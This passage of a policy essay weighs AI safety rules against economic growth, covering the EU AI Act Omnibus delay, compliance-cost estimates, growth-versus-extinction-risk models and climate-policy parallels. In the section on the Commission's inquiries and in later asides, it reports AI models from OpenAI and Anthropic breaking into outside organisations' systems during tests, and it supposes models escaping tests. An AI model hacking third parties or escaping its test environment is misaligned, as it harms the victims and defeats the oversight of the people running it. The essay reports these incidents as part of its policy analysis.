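The Commission did not publish an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the costs and benefits of different options. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no options worth comparing. That is unconvincing, since a six-month delay was an obvious alternative to the sixteen-month one. Without an assessment, nobody officially estimated how much harm to job applicants, borrowers or patients the high-risk rules would have prevented during the delay.

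### Complaints from both directions

Critics argue that the EU has begun to deregulate without calling it deregulation. Before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argued that European policymakers had come to see the EU's digital rules as a disadvantage. It noted that the Commission had withdrawn a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, and it expected officials to implement existing laws so flexibly that they would lose much of their effect. Digital rights groups such as EDRi warned that the Omnibus could weaken oversight and delay the high-risk rules without a clear timeline, according to EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package*. The final law sets fixed dates, which addresses the complaint about the timeline but not the one about oversight.

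The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* reports that other civil society organisations expected severe abuses of human and labour rights. The EU's laws against discrimination and on personal data still apply during the delay, so a woman whom a program rejects for a job can sue if she suspects bias. But she will find it harder to prove her case if the developer never had to examine the program's training data or keep records.

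Critics also blame lobbying. The headline of Mukherjee and Meijer's (2025) Reuters report, *EU*, attributed the proposed delay to "Big Tech pushback". But the companies that publicly asked for a clock-stop included some of Europe's biggest manufacturers, and several governments supported them, according to PPC Land's *Former ECB chief demands GDPR cuts and AI Act pause*.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, tried to exempt German industry from the AI Act, which delayed the last round of negotiations by a week, according to The Brussels Times. Businesses had complained that overlapping rules made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. Merz secured separate treatment for machinery, but the Greens in the European Parliament say that negotiators blocked further exemptions. The Greens also welcomed the survival of the rules for models like ChatGPT. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner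 responsible for technology, said the agreement made innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", Finance Connect reported. The agreement did not weaken most of the written requirements, but it did lower the bar by giving companies extra months before they have to meet them.

### Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic

Six days after the Omnibus entered into force, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate a model, require changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

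The first cases concern that summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether any victims were based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the Act in practice.

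Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

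If the exemption covers the tests, any developer could run a dangerous model for months before release and accidentally hack other people's computers without breaking the EU's AI rules. The Commission had promised in November 2025 to explain the exemption, but mainly with companies that develop medicines and medical devices in mind.

Even a preliminary inquiry shows that the Commission is willing to use the Act against the leading developers, despite the Trump administration's threat of tariffs over digital rules. The Commission may still be unwilling to impose a large fine or take a popular model off the market. Either step would be a better test of its resolve, particularly if European companies relied on the model.

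### Why the frontier rules survived

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules on hiring and credit, even though AI already affects millions of people in those areas, and kept rules against disasters that have not happened. They did so partly because of timing. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and most major developers had signed a code that explained how to meet them, so postponing those duties would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. The high-risk rules were much easier to postpone because they had not taken effect and their standards were unfinished.

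The two sets of rules also impose costs on different companies. Only a few developers train models large enough to face the extra duties, and most of them are American or Chinese, with Mistral an exception. The high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers throughout Europe, the same companies that Draghi expected to raise productivity by using AI. A government would therefore relax the high-risk rules first whether it wanted to protect growth at home or was giving in to domestic lobbying.

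If American pressure had been the main cause of the amendment, the obvious concession would have been to relax the rules for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers. American firms also sell high-risk systems, so they benefit from the delay, but it is hard to believe that a Commission acting mainly out of fear of Trump would have kept its power to fine OpenAI.

Growing fear of frontier models may have helped to protect the rules, but the break-ins of summer 2026 cannot be the reason, because negotiators had reached their agreement in May. The ban on nudification apps suggests that lawmakers will also act quickly on everyday harm when the victims are easy to identify and hardly any respectable companies lose money. Bias in hiring software is harder to see, and most people it affects never find out why they didn't get an interview.

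Draghi's change of view supports the explanation based on readiness. In 2024 his report presented the extra duties for the largest models as a barrier to growth. A year later, with a code of practice in place, he raised no objection to them in his speech and asked to pause only the rules that companies did not yet know how to follow. If growth alone had decided the matter, the duties he first complained about should have been among the first to go.

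The reason for the postponement may become clearer in 2027. If the standards are finished by then and governments still ask for more time, they will no longer be able to cite delays by the committee that writes the standards.

### How much Europe gave up for growth

Little growth was at stake in the delay itself. The Commission estimated that the AI part of the package would save companies and authorities €297 million to €433 million. Even the higher sum, if saved every year, would be about 0.002% of the EU's annual output. The whole digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, was supposed to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. These figures leave out the value of any new products that companies might have abandoned because of the rules, which the Commission did not estimate. Europe also has a small AI industry, so its hopes for growth, like Britain's,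 depend mostly on using AI.

Officials openly and repeatedly gave growth as a reason. Marilena Raouna, who spoke for the Council when it reached the May agreement, praised the deal for strengthening Europe's "overall competitiveness". Officials also argued that companies could not sensibly comply before anyone had told them how. They did not argue, as Sacks did in Washington, that AI was too important to the economy to regulate.

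The EU postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, and some systems that go on sale in the meantime will be permanently exempt. It kept nearly all of the requirements, left the duties for frontier models unchanged, added two bans and gave the AI Office more power. On balance, frontier developers face stricter supervision than they did before the Omnibus.

The missing standards justify a good part of the delay, because a rule that nobody knows how to follow protects people poorly. That part did not put growth ahead of safety. But the missing standards do not clearly justify the additional six to eight months, and nobody claimed that biased hiring software or faulty medical devices had become less dangerous. Those months are therefore the most likely European case of putting growth ahead of safety, although caution about the next set of deadlines would also explain them, as would lobbying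 by European manufacturers, whose influence is clearest in the separate treatment of machinery.

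## What AI safety rules cost compared with the growth at stake

Many officials have said that AI safety rules would reduce growth, but few have estimated by how much. The existing estimates help test the third link in the chain, that such rules reduce the growth from AI.

### What companies would pay

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It covers the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest that EU negotiators were then considering, and counts only the cost of work that developers were not already doing.

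| Cost per model | Trained with 10^24 calculations | Trained with 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests by the developer | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.8 million | €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

For the smaller model, the estimate in the first row is based on five extra employees working for three months at San Francisco salaries. Testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. The larger model therefore costs less than twice as much to test, although it costs about 33 times as much to build.

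The Future Society wanted stricter rules and published these figures to influence the negotiations. It left out the cost of releasing a model late or repairing faults found in testing, and the final Act differs from the draft. Still, even if the true cost for the larger model were ten times as high, it would be 0.7% of the investment.

An American estimate is smaller still. The Commerce Department, acting under Biden's AI order, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report large training runs every quarter and then answer questions about their safety tests and security. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. At $100 an hour, that would cost $500,000 a year.

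In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) works this out as 333 hours per company and doubts that it is enough. Industry groups had told the department that the estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. This is a weak method, but even the highest answer is only about seven months' work for one person.

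Rules for ordinary uses of AI cost much more, because they apply to far more companies. California's privacy rules on automated decisions could cover up to 52,326 businesses, and the official estimate of their first-year cost is $835 million. Rinehart puts the ten-year cost at $18 billion to $28 billion. This looks like an arithmetic error, because the official figures he quotes, $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, add up to $2 billion to $3 billion.

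Compliance also costs more for small products relative to their size. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) cites an EU estimate of €29,277 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost, and considers that estimate too low. By contrast, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to present a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough to release. It expects this to cost more than lighter rules, but only for a few developers that can afford it.

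### Three rules and a year of growth

An example can show how much growth different kinds of rule put at risk. The assumptions are illustrative:

- The economy produces $30 trillion a year and is growing by 2.1%.
- AI investment supplies 0.73 percentage points of that growth, as Federal Reserve economists estimated for early 2026 after subtracting imports, and would do so for a full year.
- Investment in computers, related equipment and software amounts to 4% of GDP, as Furman found for 2025. Treating all of it as AI investment overstates the losses.
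- Americans produce 62% of whatever companies would stop buying. That was the share of AI's contribution left after imports in early 2026, when it fell from 1.18 points to 0.73.

If a disclosure duty required a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue to spend $25 million a year on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, the cost would be 0.05% of its revenue. That $25 million is many times the published estimates. Ten such developers would spend $250 million a year in total, less than 0.001% of GDP.

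*A testing rule that displaces 5% of a year's AI investment.* A testing rule would probably cost developers money mainly by delaying releases. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year, a three-month delay could cost the developer up to $2.5 billion, a hundred times the cost of disclosure. Investors who expect such delays might build fewer data centres.

Removing 5% of all AI investment cuts spending by 0.2% of GDP. Americans would have produced 62% of what that spending bought, so growth falls by about 0.12 percentage points. The simplest calculation, 5% of 0.73, gives only 0.04 points because it removes only 5% of the *increase* in investment.

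Under a full pause, developers could not train new models. If companies kept building data centres at last year's pace, AI investment would stop growing and the economy would lose the whole 0.73 points of growth. Companies would probably build less, since they need many of the data centres for future models. If they cut their investment by half, they would remove another 2% of GDP in spending, or 1.24 points after subtracting imports, bringing the total loss to about 2 points.

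| Rule | Growth lost in the year | Growth left |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, ten developers | less than 0.001 points | 2.1% |
| Testing, 5% of the increase in investment | 0.04 | 2.06% |
| Testing, 5% of all AI investment | 0.12 | 1.98% |
| Pause, investment stays level | 0.73 | 1.37% |
| Pause, investment halves | about 2.0 | about 0.1% |

The growth objection to disclosure is therefore very weak, because the loss would be too small to detect in the national accounts, let alone in election results. The objection to a pause is strong, because an economy growing at 0.1% is close to recession. Under Fair's equation, losing 2 percentage points of growth in an election year would lower the vote share of the president's party by about 1.3 points, and by more if the loss also turned strong quarters into weak ones.

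The estimates for a pause could easily be too high or too low. Furman guessed that other industries would make up about half of the lost growth, and if so, the estimates are too high. A crash in share prices would make them too low, and they also leave out any productivity gains that would arrive later.

Losing 2 points of growth is a strong objection to a pause, but it can still be outweighed. A government has to compare the lost output with how much the pause would reduce the chance of disaster.

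### How long to accept a risk of extinction

Suppose a society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, but in every year that it runs there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when such a society should carry on and when it should stop. The working paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out the reasoning:

1. If growth is *g* a year, consumption per person after *T* years is *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *c*₀ is consumption at the start. If the yearly risk is *δ*, the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−*δT*).
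2. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by *g*. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones uses *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Formally, *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u* is the wellbeing people get from consumption and *u*′ is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more.
3. The society should continue as long as *g* is greater than *δ* × *v*(*c*). It should stop at the level of consumption *c*\* where *v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*.

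Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000. Each consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, and the society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10. With a 2% risk, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below *v*, so the society should never switch the AI on.

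As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on a number that economists call *γ*. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich she is. If *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing can never pass a ceiling. For *γ* = 2 the formula becomes *v* = 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption set at 1, so *v* reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Jones gets these results for a 1% yearly risk:

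| *γ* | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running it | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

He calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up". The useful result is that the answer depends heavily on assumptions nobody can measure well. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the time to run the AI from 40 years to none, and raising *γ* from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from a third to 4%.

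In a second version, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% for good. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because people already have nearly all the well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because people can weigh years gained directly against years lost. The case for taking risks with AI is therefore much stronger if AI cures diseases than if it only raises GDP, although ministers usually cite GDP to defend taking those risks.

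The model mostly leaves out politics. A single planner acts in everyone's interest, knows the risk and can switch the AI off at any moment. There are no rival countries that would keep using AI after the planner stopped, or companies lobbying to keep it running for another year. Jones does identify one source of political conflict. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk than rich people.

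He also leaves out the options of spending money to make AI safer or waiting until it is safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a later paper of his on how much to spend. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, looks at pauses. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, it found that some pause is best in certain cases.

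Jones's rule also gives a rough test for the measures whose costs were estimated earlier. A testing rule that left consumption permanently 0.12% lower would be worth having if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.12/6, or 0.02 percentage points, which is one chance in 5,000. A pause that left consumption permanently 2% lower would have to cut the chance by about 0.33 points, or one in 300. If the yearly risk is anywhere near 1%, a pause could pass this test, but only if researchers used the time to make AI safer, because otherwise the pause would only postpone the risk.

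### Whether faster growth is safer

A pause could even add to the danger if existing technology is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

One argument for faster growth is that it shortens the time a society spends at risk. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 40 years, the total risk is 18%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 20 years and lowers the risk to 9.5%. A society that stops halfway remains exposed to the 0.5% annual risk, and its chance of lasting another 500 years is about 8%.

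This helps only if later stages are safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner have an economic reason to expect that they will be. In their model, technology at level *A* lets people consume up to *A*. They actually consume a share *x* of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process. The yearly risk is

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *δ̄* is a constant and β is greater than α, which is greater than zero. Better technology therefore raises the risk if people keep consuming the same share. But if they hold their consumption steady and put all further gains into safety, the risk falls.

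A poor society consumes everything and spends nothing on safety, so its risk grows with its technology. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", because some economists think pollution follows the same path as countries develop. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1, which is also the condition for caution in Jones's model.

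In their simulation, *γ* is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain for that much progress.

Three assumptions matter a great deal if we want to apply this to AI.

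One assumption is that the danger comes from *having* a technology, but it may instead come from *developing* it, as when a new model breaks out of a test. If every new model carries the same fixed risk, building ten models creates the same total risk whether it takes two years or ten years, but going slower is safer if haste makes each model riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous.

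Another assumption is that all technologies speed up together, but an AI boom may bring more capable models forward by five years and the methods for controlling them by only one. In the paper's own example, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to a 2020 version of the model. In that version, risk grew with consumption, but he thinks the most worrying risks come from technology. The 2024 version links risk to technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection.

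The model's third assumption is that the government always chooses the best policy, so it becomes stricter as the country becomes richer. The claim about growth and safety rules is that governments become more lenient when they rely on an industry for growth. Both tendencies could operate at once, because a richer public may want more protection while the treasury depends more heavily on the companies that would have to provide it. If the second tendency is stronger, faster growth doesn't improve safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

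Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is "not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies", since growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Some readers have still taken the model as a case against slowing AI at all. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." A revised version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against a six-month pause on one technology, and it has almost no bearing on a duty to report accidents.

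### A regulator who waits too long

Governments often postpone AI rules because they want to learn more first. Newsom asked for evidence before he would sign a law, and the EU wanted technical standards. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) asks whether a regulator who waits will still be able to act once she knows what to do.

His argument uses no equations. Regulators learn about a technology's harms mostly by watching people use it, but more use also makes the industry larger and therefore more politically powerful. By the time regulators have identified the right rule, the companies may be strong enough to block it.

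Suppose a regulator needs four years to learn which AI safety rule works, but the industry becomes powerful enough to block any rule after three. If the industry grows twice as fast, she learns in two years, but the industry can block her after eighteen months. Changing the speed of growth doesn't help her, because she learns faster only when the industry also gains power faster. She would have to learn in a way that doesn't depend on the industry's growth, such as by testing models before release, or stop the industry from turning its wealth into influence.

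Callander thinks an industry's influence depends on how many voters work in it and its supply chain, whether the public likes it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where votes matter most. As a warning, he points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

AI companies have plenty of money but employ few people, and most Americans think the technology is moving too fast. The companies' campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms, and Illinois passed a stricter law than California had managed to pass when the industry was smaller. So a regulator's power doesn't always shrink as an industry grows. Accidents and public anger can restore that power, but a government that relies on them has to wait for something to go wrong.

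This is the only one of the three models that explains the defeat of safety rules through politics, without assuming that the state needs growth. Elected officials want votes, organised groups deliver them, and officials ignore voters who don't follow an issue. The regulator can therefore lose even if her rule would barely affect the economy, which may be why companies have defeated some rules that would have cost very little.

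Callander suggests two remedies. Legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI now, before they know exactly what it should do. Companies might capture the agency, so its design matters. Legislators could also keep the industry politically divided, for example by separating the businesses with the most money from those with the most jobs. Splitting up businesses this way would be a far bigger intervention than any of the safety laws, and he doesn't say how a legislature too weak to pass a testing rule could do it.

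### What a government that wanted only lasting growth would do

Even a finance minister who cares only about output over the next fifty years should refuse a technology that adds 0.73% a year to output if it brings more than a 0.73% yearly chance of ending the economy. Such a minister puts no value on people's lives beyond what they consume, which makes *v* equal to 1 in Jones's formula.

By the same reasoning, she should accept a testing rule that permanently costs 0.12% of output if it cuts the chance of total ruin by more than 0.12 percentage points. If the threat were instead an AI-assisted attack that would permanently destroy a tenth of the economy, the rule would break even by making the attack 1.2 percentage points less likely.

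She would certainly require developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. This costs almost nothing, and she would learn which dangers are real before paying for anything more expensive. She would probably require tests of the largest models, because the tests are cheap compared with the models and a single accident could scare investors and customers away from the whole industry. Customers' trust may also add to growth, though the evidence is thin. She would insist that developers protect their models from theft, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

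She would also ask for the legal power to stop a release, and would do so early, while the industry was still too weak to block the request. The power costs little until somebody uses it, provided investors know roughly when that might happen. She would oppose a long pause unless she had good evidence of a large risk and a plan for reducing it during the pause.

Finance ministers seldom look fifty years ahead. If the chance of a disaster is 0.5% a year, there is a 99% chance that none will happen in the two years before an election, while a cancelled data centre lowers the growth figures at once. A minister who thinks this way still has no reason to fear a disclosure rule, but she may well delay safety tests.

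## Where the comparison with climate policy holds and where it fails

Three of the seven cases come from climate policy, so their value as evidence depends on how closely AI policy resembles climate policy. The table's last column compares the two on how likely governments are to put growth ahead of safety.

| Feature | Climate policy | AI safety policy | Subordination in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Growth now, most damage later | Growth now, worst damage later | About as likely |
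| Borders | Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet | People can use or copy a model anywhere | About as likely |
| Rivals | Fear of losing factories to China | Fear of losing the lead to China | As likely, or more |
| Cost of the rules | Official estimates far apart | Few estimates, and AI's share of growth in dispute | About as likely |
| Who must change | Nearly everyone | Perhaps 15 companies | Less likely |
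| Safer substitutes | Cheap for electricity, scarce for flying | The same abilities bring growth and danger | More likely |
| How harm arrives | Mostly gradually | Possibly all at once | More likely before an accident, less likely after one |
| The industry's position | Mostly against limits | Several leading developers want restraint | Less likely |

### What the two fields share

Burning fuel and building data centres both add to GDP immediately, while the worst damage, if it comes, will probably come after the current government has left office. Much of it will also fall on other countries. Suppose a testing rule would cost Britain £3 billion and spare the world £60 billion of expected damage, spread across countries in proportion to their output. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, so it would avoid only £1.8 billion of damage. A government that counted only its own citizens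 would reject the rule, even though the benefit to the world would be twenty times the cost.

An AI law does more for the country that passes it than a carbon limit does. If Britain keeps an untested model out of its hospitals, British patients are safer whatever other countries do, whereas cutting British emissions barely changes British weather. But the law can't stop a criminal abroad from attacking those hospitals with the same model.

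Fear of rivals is probably stronger in AI than in climate policy, because officials worry about military power as well as lost sales. Climate policy also suggests that including China in an agreement may not be enough to keep the United States in it. China accepted a target under the Paris Agreement of 2015, and President Trump still withdrew the United States twice. He complained that the terms were too easy on China, so rivalry still mattered, but he also complained about the cost to American workers.

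Disagreement over costs helped opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, with official estimates ranging from 0.1% to 4.2% of GDP. In the AI debate, people argue mostly about how much growth the industry supplies, and much less about what safety rules would cost.

### A few firms instead of everyone

A limit on carbon dioxide affects everyone who drives, heats a home or runs a factory, while a rule for frontier models affects only a handful of developers and adds no visible cost to voters' bills. Governments should therefore be less likely to subordinate AI safety to growth than they are with climate policy, since they can protect the public without burdening much of the economy.

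The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often win even when the public has more at stake. If a disclosure rule costs each of ten developers $25 million a year, each has good reason to spend a few million on lobbyists to get rid of it. If the rule is worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans, it is worth $3.4 billion a year in total, but no individual has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist. The cuts to the California and New York bills fit this pattern, although a state treasury can also come to depend on a few firms, as California's has.

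### Growth and danger from the same abilities

British power companies could replace coal because their customers only wanted electricity, which wind could also supply. Frontier models have no such replacement. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find it for a thief, so a rule that limits this ability removes some of the growth along with the danger. Governments are therefore more likely to put growth ahead of safety rules than they were to put it ahead of phasing out coal. AI is closer to aviation, where British ministers want a third runway at Heathrow despite their climate targets.

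But most of the disputed rules don't limit AI's abilities, much as a catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust without keeping the driver from getting to work. Developers can refuse dangerous requests, check who is asking before they unlock the strongest hacking tools, and guard a model's weights, all without affecting most customers.

How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards work. Doubts about them led American officials to suspend two Anthropic models in June 2026, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. If no safeguard works, the only protection left is to withhold the model, which does conflict with growth.

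### Damage that may come all at once

Scientists measure global warming every year, so a government that postpones a climate rule can estimate the effect of the delay. *Environmental policy stringency and CO2 emissions*, a study of more than 50 industries in 30 countries, found that tightening policy by one unit on an OECD index was associated with 4% lower emissions after two years in an industry with typical fuel use. Postponing such a step therefore means slightly higher emissions, and a later government can make up some of the difference.

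Postponing a test for frontier models will most likely do no visible harm, but in rare cases it could contribute to a catastrophe. A minister who delays the test five years in a row and sees no disaster will feel vindicated each time, even if the danger was growing. Until there is an accident, this makes governments more likely to subordinate safety rules to growth.

An AI accident could quickly reverse the political pressure on safety rules. In 1962, less than a year after doctors linked the drug thalidomide to severe birth defects, the US Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked and gave regulators more control over trials. Climate campaigners seldom get such an opportunity, because no flood has one obvious culprit.

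*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on an AI risk forum, warns against relying on such a moment. Nobody knows when or how it would come, and an accident bad enough to convince people would mean models were already very capable. The industry might also win support for supposedly safer versions. In 2026, Washington responded to the break-ins by AI models with a voluntary accord, which supports these doubts. But nobody was physically hurt, so the break-ins don't show how Congress would react to deaths.

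The contrast with climate can also be exaggerated. An ice sheet may pass a point of no return, and AI may do much of its damage slowly, for instance by taking over decisions that people used to make.

### Companies that ask for limits

Coal and oil interests helped pay for the campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, whereas the heads of several leading AI laboratories asked governments in September 2026 to help them slow down. It is hard for a minister to argue that restraint will ruin an industry when its leaders are requesting it, although Trump did argue this. AI developers also have a reason to accept limits that coal companies lacked, because a slowdown that binds all developers leaves each with roughly the same share of the market, while a carbon limit shrinks the market for coal.

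A company risks little by supporting a rule in principle if nobody expects it to pass. ExxonMobil, BP and Shell backed a plan for an American carbon tax in 2017. Four years later, Greenpeace journalists secretly filmed an Exxon lobbyist saying that no such tax would happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. Exxon's chief executive disowned the remarks. The AI developers may well be more sincere, but the test is how they treat bills that could become law. In the spring, the industry had complained about even a voluntary 90-day preview for officials.

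### Climate concern in recessions

If people care about distant dangers only when they feel secure, a recession should make it easier for governments to abandon protective rules. Researchers have tested this for climate change, and the recession after the 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm it. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009.

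Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there made fewer Google searches for "global warming" and, in national surveys, became less likely to say that it was happening. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) reached a similar conclusion from about thirty years of American opinion polls and checked it against European surveys. They thought that party politics, media coverage and the weather could not explain the sudden fall in concern, and they expected concern to recover along with the job market. Their later overview, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, traces the same pattern through recessions since the 1970s.

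Polls like these usually question different people each time. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) instead used surveys of the same 1,000 or so Americans in 2008 and 2011. According to E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, local unemployment, falling house prices and self-reported hardship did not significantly reduce their concern. Support for climate policy fell where members of Congress had voted against environmental measures, which suggests that voters were following politicians. These findings seriously challenge the earlier studies, but 1,000 people are too few to rule out a small effect. The recession also weakened support indirectly if it was the reason those politicians voted as they did.

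A third answer is that the effect exists only in part of the population. Using another survey that followed the same Americans over time, *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (Meyer, 2021) found that concern varied with the economy among people in the labour force but generally not among students or the retired.

The Covid pandemic allowed a harsher test, and two studies of Britain seem to disagree about the result. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. Their rating of how serious it was for their own families, the fourth measure, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.

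Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, used a much larger survey, with about 61,000 responses from November 2019 and June 2020. Between those months, the average response moved 0.26 points towards growth on a 0 to 10 scale between prioritising the environment and prioritising economic growth. The share of people who named climate change or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points. People who had begun to worry about their living costs moved strongly towards growth, which suggests that financial worries contributed to the shift, and not only fear of the virus.

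The two results are compatible because people believed in the danger as much as before but gave it slightly lower priority. Even in one of the worst slumps in British history the change was small, so a minister who drops a climate rule in an ordinary recession can't easily claim that the public demanded it. Support can also fall without a recession. Ipsos' *UK’s sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies falls sharply* found a steep drop in support by 2025, when the economy was growing slowly and Conservative politicians had turned against net zero.

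Concern about AI might not fall in a recession. Many people think climate rules threaten jobs, so they may want fewer rules when jobs are scarce. With AI, most people expect the technology itself to destroy jobs, so a rise in unemployment could make them want more control over it. But voters might ask for protection from layoffs rather than rules against catastrophic accidents.

### If AI investment falls

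The next recession could start with AI itself. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* estimates that American households would lose about $10 trillion if share prices fell by a quarter. People tend to spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. AI-related investment had also been adding about 0.35 percentage points more to annual growth than it used to. Losing both that consumption and the extra contribution from investment would lower growth by about one percentage point.

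Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, calculates that American shares would lose around $40 trillion if they returned to their historic average relative to profits. If people spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $800 billion, or about 2.6% of GDP, although foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss. The Economic Policy Institute is somewhat reassured that companies had mostly paid for data centres out of profits, so a crash need not cause bank failures as in 2008. Baker, writing later in the boom, worries that AI companies have been financing one another.

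A government in this position would have strong reasons to protect the industry. Investors would already be nervous, and Block's theory predicts that officials would drop any policy that might frighten investors further. California would have a deficit of up to $35 billion to close. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer expects the companies to ask for public money and urges governments to refuse it. If a government did lend to a developer, it would have a financial interest in the developer releasing its next model on time.

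Rescuing companies can also give governments power over them. In May 2009, while the US government was keeping General Motors and Chrysler in business, President Obama announced much stricter fuel-economy standards, and the carmakers accepted them.

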